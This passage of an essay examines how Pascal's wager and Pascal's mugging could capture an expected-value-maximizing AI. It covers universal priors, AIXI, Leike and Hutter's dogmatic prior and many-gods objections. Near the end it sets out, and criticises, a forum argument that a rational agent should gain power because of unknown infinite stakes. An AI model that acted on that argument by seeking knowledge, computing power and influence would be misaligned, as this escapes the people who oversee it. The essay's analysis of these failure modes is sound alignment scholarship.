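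If an agent works from a list of hypotheses, a programmer can exclude religions by leaving them off the list. The agent could then never find out that the programmer was wrong. The programmer would also have to recognize every other hypothesis with an infinite payoff, including those that don't mention a god. For example, a filter that removed only religions would miss a physical theory under which paperclip production could continue forever.

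Another of Pascal's arguments relies on dominance, the rule that one should choose an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. Hájek and Jackson think this argument should move a person who gives God probability zero but still considers God possible. An expected-value maximizer has no such rule. Even if it did, the rule wouldn't favor the missionary campaign in the paperclip case, because the campaign leaves the agent with fewer paperclips if Catholicism is false.

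### Infinitesimal, imprecise and undefined probabilities

Infinitesimal probabilities look like a compromise, because they satisfy regularity and can still cancel an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson credit Pascal with the first reference to such probabilities, in a passage about a game with "an infinity of chances" of which only one is yours. They also describe how the philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers considers whether the infinite range of possible gods could justify giving Pascal's God an infinitesimal probability.

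The protection depends on the size of the reward. A probability of 1/ω cancels a reward of ω paperclips, but if the religion promises ω², the expected reward is ω, which is still infinite. The designer would therefore have to know in advance how large an infinity each religion offers. A program could handle the arithmetic by storing a separate coefficient for each power of ω, but the agent would be nearly as unable to learn from evidence as it is with a probability of zero. Evidence that is a million times more likely if the religion is true would multiply an infinitesimal probability by a million, leaving it infinitesimal. Only evidence that had an infinitesimal or zero probability under every rival hypothesis could raise the religion to an ordinary probability.

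An imprecise probability is a range instead of a single number. Hájek and Jackson give the example of whether your neighbor has a can of tuna in the pantry, to which most people couldn't honestly assign a single probability. Hájek has argued that the wager fails for anyone whose range for God's existence includes zero. The philosopher Susanna Rinard replied that if God's existence is contingent, a defender of regularity, who already rules out a single probability of zero, can also rule out ranges that include zero.

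A program can easily store a range of probabilities, but it also needs a rule for choosing with one. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range, which protects the agent from promises of heaven but not from threats of hell. Suppose the agent's range for Catholicism runs from 0 to 1%. The campaign does worst at 0, where it yields fewer paperclips than the factories, so the agent builds factories. If the infinite reward is replaced with an infinite punishment for building factories, the factories do worst at 1%, where their expected value is −∞, so the agent runs the campaign.

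The agent might also have no probability for the hypothesis. Hájek and Jackson connect this with apophatic theology, which holds that God is beyond all human description. A program still has to handle the missing number. If it skips the hypothesis, it behaves as though the probability were zero. If it reports an error for every option whose value depends on that number, it can't rank anything, because factories and missionary work both have an outcome if God exists.

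Gaps can also appear in the agent's predictions about itself. Hájek extends his point about mixed strategies to deliberation, arguing that a person who might eventually wager may as well keep deliberating. Some philosophers answer that you can't rationally hold probabilities about a choice while you are making it. Hájek and Jackson respond that the expected utility of deliberating would then be undefined, and since infinity does not exceed an undefined quantity, wagering still wouldn't have the higher expected utility. Whether a machine has such probabilities depends on its design. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with the world's responses, and an agent like that would have the probabilities Hájek's argument needs.

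### The universal prior

So far somebody has had to set each religion's probability by hand. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, sets it by formula. Marcus Hutter later built AIXI on it, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes reward in a world it doesn't know beforehand. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Treat each hypothesis as a computer program. The program takes in the agent's actions and puts out what the agent observes next, including a reward.
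2. Fix a programming language, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the hypothesis's predictions.
3. Give the hypothesis a weight of 2^−K.
4. Predict by averaging all the programs' predictions according to their weights, and adjust the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation.
5. Take the action with the highest expected future reward under that average, which researchers call the universal mixture.

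The formula 2^−K is the chance of producing one particular K-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 20-bit hypothesis therefore gets a probability of about one in a million, and a 100-bit hypothesis about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Meulemans and colleagues note that the scheme combines Occam's razor, since simpler theories get more weight, with Epicurus's maxim of keeping every theory that fits the observations.

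Heaven and hell are both on the list. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that an environment paying the maximum reward forever is computable, as is one paying nothing forever, and they describe another in which the agent's first action decides between the two. A world that rewards worship needs only a little more. Take the program for the ordinary world and add an instruction: once the agent has worshipped, pay the maximum reward from then on. If the addition costs 200 bits, the new program has 2^−200 times the weight of the ordinary one, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. That is a minute fraction, but an infinite reward would make it decisive. (An instruction that rewards *refusing* to worship is about as short, which matters for the many-gods objection.)

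Experience doesn't reduce this fraction as long as the agent never worships, because both programs then predict the same observations and Bayes' rule keeps their relative weights the same.

AIXI would ignore the worship program under these weights. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it discounts later rewards so that their total stays finite. If the best possible future is worth 1, the worship program can add at most its own tiny weight to the value of worshipping. Without a limit on rewards, the sum over programs may not converge, as Peter de Blanc proved for a broad class of utility functions.

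No machine can run the whole procedure, because AIXI is not computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes this and describes approximations that in principle improve with more computing power. A real agent would work from a much smaller set of hypotheses, and its designer would again have some say over which gods that set includes.

### Gods that no program can describe

AIXI gives weight to a hypothesis only if a program can approximate its probabilities from below. Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI itself doesn't meet this condition, so a world that contains another AIXI gets no weight. A god who could always tell whether a given program will ever stop running would be excluded for a similar reason, since no computer can do this in general.

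The universal prior therefore violates regularity, although it is often described as open-minded. An agent with this prior effectively gives zero probability to some hypotheses that seem possible. If one of them is true, the usual proof that the agent's predictions will converge on the truth does not apply.

This offers little protection from the wager, though. At any moment the agent has made only finitely many observations, and a program can reproduce any finite stretch of a god's behavior from a stored table. Even if the agent cannot represent a god of unlimited knowledge, it can represent a program that acts like one for the next thousand years and rewards worship forever after. Researchers have also been widening the list, which allows it to include more gods. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves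 consult the oracle, so that agents can represent worlds containing other agents like themselves.

Some programs stop producing output partway through. No algorithm can exclude them all, so the probabilities for what happens next may add up to less than one. Researchers usually treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, with no reward afterward. This is a substantive assumption about death, adopted largely for mathematical convenience. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument for it. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, which turns the universal mixture into a set of probability distributions.

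Hájek's escape from the wager relies on a range of probabilities for God's existence that reaches down to zero. Every distribution in Wyeth and Hutter's set gives each event at least as much probability as the original mixture did, so if the mixture gave endless reward after worship a positive probability, the range starts above zero. The decision rule they study is equivalent to choosing by the worst case, and they say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify such pessimism.

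### The dogmatic prior

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for "reward whoever prays" would give some religious hypotheses very short programs. For pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters in the long run, because switching languages changes each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits and adds only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter showed that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts. Their main example is a dogmatic prior, a universal prior under which the agent expects zero reward forever if it departs from a given policy.

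A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations. Write V for the expected value of following a policy from some point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is:

*Take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε above zero. There is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After any history in which the agent has followed π, if V under ξ is still above ε, then the next action π prescribes is the only optimal action under ξ′.*

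The proof builds an environment called ν. While the agent obeys π, ν produces exactly the observations and rewards that ξ would. At the first disobedient action it switches to reward 0 and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture gives ν a very large weight:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This still counts as a universal mixture, because every environment that had positive weight in ξ keeps some of it.

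Suppose the agent obeys. Since ν and ξ make identical predictions along that path, no observation favors either, and after rescaling their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). The agent then compares its options:

| | If ν is right, weight 1/(1 + ε) | If ξ is right, weight ε/(1 + ε) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey π | V | V | at least V |
| Disobey | 0 | at most 1 | at most ε/(1 + ε) |

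Because ε/(1 + ε) is less than ε, and V is greater than ε, obeying is better.

Let ε be 0.01 and let π be a life of reciting prayers, worth 0.02 under ξ. Suppose some other life would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no hell. The agent gives hell a probability of about 99%, so switching to the other life is worth about 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps praying, although without the hell hypothesis it would consider the other life fifty times as valuable.

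The agent leaves only when obeying has almost no expected value. If the expected value of praying fell to 0.005, the agent would leave, since leaving would yield 0.0099. Leike and Hutter describe this as having little left to lose. A smaller ε lowers the value at which the agent leaves, and if the agent's lifetime is finite, ε can be small enough that it never leaves. Such an agent has only finitely many possible histories, and under ξ each has positive expected value while there is still reward to come, so ε can be set below the smallest of these values. As a corollary, for any policy, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one for the agent's entire life.

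The stakes in this argument are finite, since hell gives a reward of 0, heaven could give at most 1, and discounting keeps the total bounded. Pascal's wager relies on a small probability of an enormous reward, whereas this argument relies on modest stakes and a very high probability of hell. A limit on reward would block the wager in its usual form but not this argument, because the theorem already assumes one. The policy doesn't have to be religious either. If π is "never pray", the same construction gives an agent that avoids prayer because it expects prayer to lead to hell.

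Leike and Hutter also build a universal prior under which an agent with a fixed lifetime expects the same reward from every policy, because random bits scramble its actions before they reach the environment. Pascal's wager produces the same tie between policies when the afterlife reward is plain ∞, but in Leike and Hutter's case the rewards are bounded.

One could object that no sensible person would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind these priors are unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a language natural. One test is to count the extra bits needed to run programs from an ordinary language in the suspicious one. For the dogmatic language with ε at 0.01, that number is at most seven, so this test barely counts against it. One could also require a short translation in the other direction. That would rule out very complicated policies, but a policy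 as simple as "always take action 1" adds few bits. Any such test also needs an ordinary language to start from, so someone still has to decide which languages count as ordinary.

### Why experience doesn't correct the agent

The agent may never discover that there is no hell. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that it can obey π forever even though the true environment keeps a positive weight in the dogmatic mixture. This contradicts *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), which states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in the true environment if that environment has a positive prior probability.

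AIXI does learn the value of its own behavior. Its predictions become accurate for the path it follows, but this isn't guaranteed for paths it never tries. Meulemans and colleagues accept the result. They cite the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why the conjecture that AIXI would always end up acting optimally was wrong, and add that the choice of language alone can make the prior dogmatic.

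*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) reports the same result in a small program. The agent started in the corner of a grid with a short list of possible layouts, and it assigned a high but not certain probability to the neighboring squares being traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, but only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. The grid had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run. A program that only observed events would have overcome the same bias, because its evidence wouldn't have depended on its own actions.

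### Exploration and its limits

The usual remedy is to make the agent try actions that look bad. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. With ε at 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would be a hypothesis other than ν. The agent might then disobey, and a single reward above zero would refute ν, because under ν every reward after disobedience is zero.

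An agent appears to need some randomness to be sure of ending up close to optimal in every computable environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite an earlier proof that no agent with a deterministic policy can be sure of this, and AIXI's policy is deterministic. Their own agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time. They prove that it gets arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the truth about the rewards its own behavior will bring.

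Thompson sampling can be slow to learn. When Aslanides tried it on a grid with one hidden source of reward, none of fifty runs found the reward within the first fifty steps. The agent repeatedly committed to a randomly chosen location for ten to fifteen steps, although four steps there would have been enough to rule it out with 99% confidence. It still did better than a simpler learner that explored by occasionally moving at random.

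Exploration is also dangerous if the feared hell exists. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent, BayesExp, that must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely bad for it. The optimality guarantees are less reassuring than they seem, because they compare the agent's expected reward only with the best it could expect from its current position. An agent that has explored its way into an inescapable hell counts as optimal, because its expected reward is 0 and no action could raise it.

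Leike and Hutter's hell begins as soon as the agent disobeys, so one act of disobedience can disprove it. Religious hypotheses are harder to test because they usually place hell after death. Suppose a hypothesis predicts an ordinary world until the agent is shut down, and endless zero reward afterward if it ever disobeyed. The agent could disobey a million times without harm, and both this hypothesis and the hypothesis of no hell would have predicted what it saw. Their relative probabilities would stay where the designer's choice of prior had put them.

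## Competing gods and opposite promises

An agent that gives a positive probability to a god who rewards worship has no obvious reason to rule out gods who reward followers of a different religion, or people who have none. According to the many-gods objection, these other possible gods defeat Pascal's wager. Many readers consider the objection decisive, but the versions that work best against Pascal do little to protect an AI agent from the wager.

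### From Diderot's imam to gods who reward unbelief

In the eighteenth century, the French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the wager by remarking that "an Imam could reason just as well this way." *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, by the philosopher Craig Duncan, turns this remark into a decision table in which one god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims. If both gods have a positive probability, Christian and Muslim belief each have infinite expected utility, so the wager gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It still favors either belief over unbelief, which has only finite expected utility.

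An unbeliever could add to the wager a possible god who saves everyone, which would give unbelief infinite expected value too. But Duncan points out that unbelief is still the riskier bet, because the unbeliever is saved only if that god exists, while the Christian is saved if either that god or the Christian one does.

A better reply is to add a god who saves skeptics and annihilates believers. David Hume made a similar suggestion in his *Dialogues*, though he wasn't discussing Pascal. He wrote that if human folly could offend a deity, only philosophical skeptics would deserve its indulgence. The philosopher Jeff Jordan traces the first use of such a god against the wager to an 1898 work by Leslie Stephen.

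A rival hypothesis need not involve a god. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagine undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain, a possibility that Jackson and Rogers call Atheism+. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest supreme pleasure machines that provide infinite utility whatever one believes. For a paperclip maximizer, a physical theory that allowed endless paperclip production would be a rival of the same kind.

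### Kinds of god

The philosopher Graham Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, sorts the possible gods by whom they reward:

| Kind of god | Whom it rewards |
|---|---|
| Very nice | Everyone |
| Nice | Its own followers and those of some other gods |
| Jealous | Its own followers only |
| Very perverse | Everyone except its own followers |
| Perverse | Followers of some other gods, but not its own |
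| Indifferent | No one |

Pascal's God is jealous, meaning he rewards only those who believe in him. A very nice god would reward everyone. If an agent treats all infinities as equal, giving any probability to a very nice god makes the expected value of every option infinite. If the agent's arithmetic can compare infinite amounts, very nice and indifferent gods don't affect its choice, because each adds the same amount to every option.

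Oppy also describes a "virtuous" god who rewards properly motivated virtue but never an act that rests on Pascal's calculation. This god is a problem for a human wagerer, who could abandon the calculation and try to live well instead. An expected-value maximizer can't do this, because everything it does rests on an expected-value calculation, including any decision to rewrite itself so that it stops calculating. Since this god would never reward it, the possibility that he exists adds nothing to the expected value of any of its options.

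### Exact cancellation and the lack of a unique answer

Critics of the wager sometimes claim that opposite promises cancel out, and sometimes only that rival promises leave no single best choice. These claims have very different consequences for an AI agent that maximizes expected value.

Suppose one god would give the paperclip maximizer ω paperclips for converting humanity, and another would give it ω paperclips for leaving humanity alone. (ω is an infinite number that, unlike ∞, gets smaller when halved.) If both gods have exactly the same probability *p*, each option has an expected value of *p*ω plus a finite amount. The infinite terms cancel, so the agent compares only the finite amounts and acts as it would have without considering the gods.

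With plain ∞, by contrast, the two options tie whatever the finite amounts are. If the rivals also threaten infinite punishment, as in Jackson and Rogers's table of Christianity, Islam and Atheism+, every option has undefined expected value. The wager then gives the agent no reason to choose religion, but the agent has no reason to prefer factories either. Showing that the wager gives no unique answer is enough to refute Pascal, but a designer who wants the machine to go back to ordinary work needs the infinite terms to cancel.

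Duncan calls an objection "ambitious" if it claims that any positive probability of a god who favors skeptics defeats the wager. He rejects such objections because, as Jackson and Rogers also argue, a higher chance of an infinite prize should be preferred to a lower one.

He therefore replaces ∞ with H, a finite number as large as the argument needs. Let *p*c be the probability of the god who favors Christians, *p*s the probability of the god who favors skeptics, and *f* the net finite cost of choosing Christianity over unbelief. Christianity then has the higher expected utility if

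*p*c − *p*s > *f*/H

If *f* is 10 and H is 10¹⁵, a difference in probability of more than 10⁻¹⁴ determines which choice has the higher expected value. The possibility of a rival god therefore offsets the case for believing in the Christian god only if the rival is almost exactly as probable, or more probable.

### Reversing a god in a few bits

One argument that opposite gods *are* about equally probable comes from the universal prior, in which each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. Take the program for a world that rewards worship. Reversing the god takes little more than a "not" in the condition that triggers the reward. If this adds *c* bits, the reversed god has 2^−*c* times the weight of the original:

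| Extra bits | Weight of the reversed god, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 |
| 10 | about 1/1,000 |

The infinite terms cancel only if the two gods have exactly equal weights, so even a tiny difference matters. If the original god has a weight of about 2^−200 and the opposing god takes three more bits to describe, the opposing god has one eighth of that weight. This leaves seven eighths of 2^−200 × ω, which is still infinite.

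The programming language can also determine which god the agent favors. A language with a short command for "unless" might allow a shorter description of the god who rewards refusal. A designer who picks a language for its convenience may therefore also be picking the god.

There could also be infinitely many competing gods. The philosopher Richard Gale imagined a god who rewards only believers who step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives, another who requires two cracks, and so on without end. Gale concluded that each would have only an infinitesimal probability. Oppy replies that the gods needn't be equally probable, since one can give the *n*-crack god a probability of 1/2ⁿ, which keeps every probability above zero and the total finite. The universal prior also gives them unequal weights, because larger numbers usually take more bits to write.

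### Evidence as a tie-breaker

The usual reply to invented gods is that nobody has any evidence for them, whereas established religions have scriptures, witnesses and philosophical arguments. In *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, Jackson recommends wagering on the most probable of the religions that offer infinite goods, even if that religion is itself improbable. A person who thinks that God probably doesn't exist, but that Christianity is the most likely religion if he does, therefore has a reason to wager on Christianity.

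Evidence and description length can both be measured in bits. Evidence that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival offsets one extra bit in the favored hypothesis's program. If the New Testament were a thousand times as likely to exist under a worship-rewarding god as under the reversed one, it would count for about ten bits, which would easily outweigh an extra "not" in a program.

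Scripture may not provide that much evidence. A god who rewards skepticism might want scriptures to exist as a test of credulity. Duncan grants that scripture favors the Christian god over the skeptic-favoring one, but he considers it extremely weak evidence. He cites inconsistencies between the Gospels, the decades between the events and the written accounts, how the church selected its official texts, and the miracle claims of other religions.

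He then argues on the other side that a morally perfect god wouldn't deny people salvation because of innocent beliefs, so any god who saves only one group is very improbable. The philosopher Philip Quinn had replied that salvation is a gift nobody deserves, so those who don't receive it have no grounds for complaint. Duncan responds with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. The teacher has acted wrongly even though none of the children deserved candy.

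This argument also counts against the skeptic-favoring god, but less strongly in Duncan's view. Pascal's argument is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for belief. A skeptic in that position is following the evidence, so a god who rewards skeptics rewards a kind of virtue. Because weak scriptural evidence favors one god and this slight moral advantage favors the other, Duncan concludes that humans can't judge which is more probable. His "modest" many-gods objection therefore leaves the wager without a unique answer.

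The modest objection is persuasive for people, who can decline to judge, but an agent that stores each probability as a single number has to compare the two and act on the larger, even if the difference comes from rounding error. The moral argument may not apply to such an agent either, because it needn't assume that a being able to grant infinite rewards is good. An agent that stored ranges of probability could represent Duncan's uncertainty, but it would need a rule for choosing when the ranges overlap.

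Jackson also argues that the wager rules out atheism, provided it is more likely that some traditional religion is true than that atheists go to heaven and theists to hell. This condition isn't strong enough. Suppose three exclusive religions have a probability of 0.1% each and the reversed world has 0.2%. The religions' combined probability of 0.3% meets the condition, but a person who can follow only one of them has a 0.1% chance of heaven, while an atheist has a 0.2% chance.

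### Three gods with unequal odds

A hypothetical machine is designed to save as many people as possible. Its model includes three possible gods, at most one of which exists. God A has a 0.6% probability of existing and would save only followers of religion A. God B has a 0.5% probability and would save only followers of religion B. God C has a 0.2% probability and would save only people without a religion. The machine can spread religion A, religion B or unbelief.

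If no god punishes anyone, the rule "maximize the chance of infinite reward" favors spreading A. To include hell, assume that it is exactly as bad as heaven is good, and subtract each person's chance of hell from the chance of heaven:

| | No hell | Only god B has a hell | All three gods have hells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread A | 0.6% | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1% | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1% |
| Spread B | 0.5% | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5% | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3% |
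| Spread unbelief | 0.2% | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3% | 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.9% |
| Best choice | A | B | A |

When only god B sends outsiders to hell, the machine spreads belief in B even though A is more likely to exist. When every god sends outsiders to an equally bad hell, the machine again ranks the gods by probability. The original rule would choose A in all three cases because it ignores hell.

The machine's choice is also fragile. With no hell, lowering A's probability from 0.6% to 0.4% would make it spread B instead. Mougin and Sober argue that the wager fails as prudential advice because a slight change in its assumptions can reverse it. *Pascal's wager revisited* (Jordan 1998) answers that infinite utilities make every decision robust, since the expected utility stays infinite at any positive probability. This is true of plain ∞, but if an agent's arithmetic can compare infinite amounts, small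 changes in probability can again reverse the choice, and the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one is infinite.

### Excluding the invented gods

Jordan's own solution is to give "cooked-up" theologies a probability of zero when nothing supports them beyond logical possibility. He compares them with the idea that a woman named Jones had no parents, which is logically possible but which Jones may reasonably be certain is false. A clever bookmaker could exploit this approach by offering a series of apparently fair bets that guarantee a loss, but Jordan accepts this because the bookmaker would have to be almost omniscient.

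He adds that the wager applies only to people for whom its conclusion is a live hypothesis, one they could adopt without revising large parts of what they believe. Theism is live for many people today, unlike Druidism. For an AI agent, the live hypotheses would depend on its training and design.

Both suggestions make the agent easier to capture. The invented gods blocked the wager, and excluding them leaves the established religions to compete for control of the agent. A designer who used Jordan's filter as a safety measure would help the missionary campaign by removing its most difficult rivals.

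Jordan has also argued that even if there are many possible gods, we still have reason to choose one and hope for the best, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "ecumenical" response. The objections are that infinite rewards needn't come from gods at all, and that some gods, such as Michael Martin's "perverse master", might punish their own followers.

### Bartha's stable beliefs

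Bartha, whose relative utilities score salvation at 1 and every finite outcome at 0, later tried to remove most of the rival gods by another route. Oppy sets out the argument in detail. If the wager can give someone a practical reason to change their beliefs, Bartha reasons, then acceptable beliefs should be ones that such changes would leave in place. He proposes an updating rule:

new probability of a god = old probability × (expected utility of wagering on that god ÷ average expected utility)

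The average weights each wager's expected utility by the probability of its god. Suppose a jealous god and a very nice god each start with probability 1/2. Wagering on the jealous god wins in either case, so its expected utility is 1. Wagering on the very nice god wins only if that god exists, so its expected utility is 1/2. The average is 3/4, and the jealous god's new probability is 1/2 × (1 ÷ 3/4) = 2/3. Repeating the step gives 6/7, then 42/43, and the probability approaches 1.

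Some combinations of gods make unbelief stable, so Bartha added a requirement called strong stability, which means that a set of probabilities must return to where it was even after someone adds a new god with a small probability. A single jealous god meets this requirement, but Bartha was unsure whether any other kind does.

Oppy answers with a jealous cartel, a group of gods who each reward the followers of any member and nobody else. He considers five gods, each with a starting probability of 20%: a lone jealous god, a cartel of two, a very perverse god and a very nice one. After one update, the cartel's combined share rises from 40% to about 57%, while the lone jealous god's rises only to about 21%. With further updates, the cartel's share goes to 100%. The result isn't stable in Bartha's sense, because probability can shift between the cartel's members without later updates reversing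 the shift, but Oppy sees no reason to insist on that kind of stability.

An agent that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule would not follow Bartha's rule unless someone programmed it in, because Bartha's rule would make the agent nearly certain of a jealous god without any new evidence. Even without Bartha's rule, the wager could determine what the agent does, since the agent can act on the possibility of a god it considers improbable.

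### Harsher hells and longer afterlives

Jackson and Rogers accept that there are many gods and compare them directly. They give each worldview a credence (a degree of confidence), an amount of happiness or suffering per unit of time, and a duration. They then extend the time and see what ratio the expected values approach. In their example, a fictional chooser called Peter compares eight deliberately simplified worldviews:

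| Worldview | Credence | Happiness if right | Suffering if wrong | Duration | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 50% | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 2 |
| Universalism (all are saved) | 20% | 10 | 0 | Endless | 2 |
| Plato's afterlife | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years | 2 |
| Buddhism | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years | 2 |
| Mormonism | 3% | 10 | 10 | Endless | 4 |
| Hinduism | 3% | 10 | 10 | Endless | 4 |
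| Islam | 3% | 10 | 20 | Endless | 5 |
| Christianity | 1% | 10 | 20 | Endless | 3 |

Islam wins because it has the highest credence among the exclusive, endless afterlives and a harsher hell. The result depends on how far ahead Peter looks. With these numbers, atheism leads for the first hundred years, so an agent that planned only a century ahead would remain an atheist. Plato's afterlife and Buddhism tie for the lead at 10,000 years, Buddhism leads alone at 100 trillion, and Islam overtakes it later.

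The advantage of choosing an endless, exclusive religion is the credence in it multiplied by the difference in value between its heaven and its hell. For Islam this is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9, and for Christianity it is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3. Christianity would overtake Islam, despite having a third of the credence, if the badness of the hell it threatens rose from 20 to more than 80.

Jackson and Rogers limit this kind of competition by assuming that a finite being can experience only so much pleasure in a moment. Without such a limit, they concede, one worldview's afterlife might be so much better than the others' that it would be the best bet even at a very low credence. The paperclip maximizer has no such limit, because a god can always offer more paperclips per day.

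They also respond to the worry that the list of gods never ends. Every decision table leaves out some possibilities, they say, and the choice of a religion should be no different. But while leaving out a remote possibility usually changes the totals only slightly when the stakes are finite, a missing god could reverse the choice when they are infinite.

### Backing one god, hedging or waiting

A captured agent could back the god with the highest score. It might also look for acts that please several gods at once. Jackson and Rogers note that many religions recommend prayer, attending services and giving to the poor, so someone in the wrong religion would still follow many of the right one's practices. They are replying to an objection they credit to Homer Simpson, that going to the wrong church just makes the real god madder. They compare God to a parent celebrating a wedding anniversary.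 A child who comes to the party with a gift that isn't quite right seems better than one who ignores the invitation and says the parent doesn't exist.

The machine whose goal is to save people can also hedge between gods who exclude each other by giving different people different religions. In the earlier example of gods A, B and C, without hells, suppose there are a thousand people and each person's salvation is worth ω. Converting everyone to A saves six people in expectation, while converting half to A and half to B saves 5.5. The machine therefore converts everyone to A, because a sum of expected values gives no bonus for spreading the risk.

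If infinite value is represented by plain ∞, saving one person is worth as much as saving a thousand. A machine that maximizes the chance of an infinite total would therefore try to ensure that there is at least one follower of A, one of B and one person with no religion. This raises its chance of success from 0.6% to 1.3%. Two agents with the same goal and probabilities would behave differently because their programmers handled infinity differently, with one enforcing a single faith and the other preserving a sample of each.

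The agent might also decide to study the question before acting. Suppose salvation is worth ω per person, and the agent could find out for certain which of the three gods exists, if any. This would raise each survivor's chance of salvation from 0.6% to 1.3%. If births are ignored and everyone who dies in the meantime is counted as lost, the inquiry would be worthwhile when more than about 46% of the people live to see its result.

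Real inquiry would be much less informative because claims about what happens after death are hard to test. But with infinite stakes, even a slight improvement in the odds outweighs any finite loss. Only a competing risk to the reward can justify ending the inquiry, such as the chance that people die or that someone shuts the agent down. Without such a risk, an agent could keep studying forever and never save anyone.

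### Unknown infinite stakes and the search for power

Knowledge, computing power and influence would help an agent serve almost any of these gods and find out which one to serve. An argument from online forum discussions of AI safety extends this to agents with no particular religion in mind. No agent can be certain that an outcome of infinite value doesn't exist, even if it has no idea what that outcome is, and any positive chance of such an outcome outweighs every finite goal. A rational agent should therefore gain power as the best preparation for whatever the outcome turns out to be.

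The argument's proponent thinks it refutes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. If the argument worked, every sufficiently rational agent would end up seeking power, whatever its designers intended.

One reply is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. A system doesn't automatically care about goals it might have later, or about values it has never represented. The proponent answers that an unknown goal isn't the same as no goal, just as failing to check for threats doesn't make a person safe. This is reasonable advice for someone who already wants to be safe, but it gives a system without that desire no reason to care about unknown goals. A paperclip maximizer, for example, assigns infinite value to an outcome only if it contains infinitely many paperclips.

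Other critics deny that a highly capable system must maximize expected value. It could maximize its median reward, for instance, and so disregard a tiny chance of an infinite prize. The proponent replies that humans resist such arguments only because they aren't fully rational, and that a more advanced machine would be fully rational. But a machine can follow the median rule consistently, so it could ignore the infinite prize without reasoning badly.

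Critics also point out that an action with some chance of infinite gain and some chance of infinite loss has undefined expected utility. Proponents correctly reply that this doesn't show infinite outcomes are impossible, but their conclusion that the infinite term makes seeking power the best choice depends on the mathematics working. Even if an agent had a mathematical method for comparing such actions, it would need to judge infinite rewards for gaining power more likely than infinite rewards for restraint. It might, since power is useful for so many purposes. But an outcome the agent knows nothing about gives it no evidence either way, and several of the religions that people actually follow praise humility and poverty.

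Even if the argument succeeded, it would not refute the orthogonality thesis. An agent that gathers power because power might bring infinitely many paperclips still has paperclips as its final goal. AI safety researchers already expect agents with many different goals to seek resources as a means to those goals, an idea they call instrumental convergence. An unknown infinite stake would give an expected-value maximizer another reason to seek them, and no finite loss from taking power could outweigh it.

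## Pascal's mugging, the same problem with finite stakes

Pascal's wager survives even if a designer forbids infinite rewards, which have caused most of the trouble so far. Suppose the agent's model can predict any finite number of paperclips or happy days, but never an infinite number. Ordinary arithmetic then works again, and every bet has a break-even point. But someone can always promise a finite reward large enough to make up for a tiny probability. Philosophers call this version of the wager Pascal's mugging.

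### Five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

The name comes from a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the computer simulation he claims we live in) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the power, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, 7,625,597,484,987 layers high. With four arrows, 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger than that by more than any comparison with physical objects can convey.

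Yudkowsky posed the case about an AI that reasons from something like the universal prior, which gives longer programs lower probability but ignores their running time and memory. A program that simulates 3↑↑↑↑3 people is hardly longer than one that simulates a thousand, so the stranger can threaten vastly more people while barely lowering the probability that his threat is real. Yudkowsky grants that magic powers take far more bits to specify than the English phrase suggests. But even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

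A person would dismiss the threat and keep the money. Yudkowsky says he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI would not doubt itself this way, because it doesn't read through its code and correct whatever seems unreasonable. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, the fate of the Earth would count for nothing in its calculation next to the threat.

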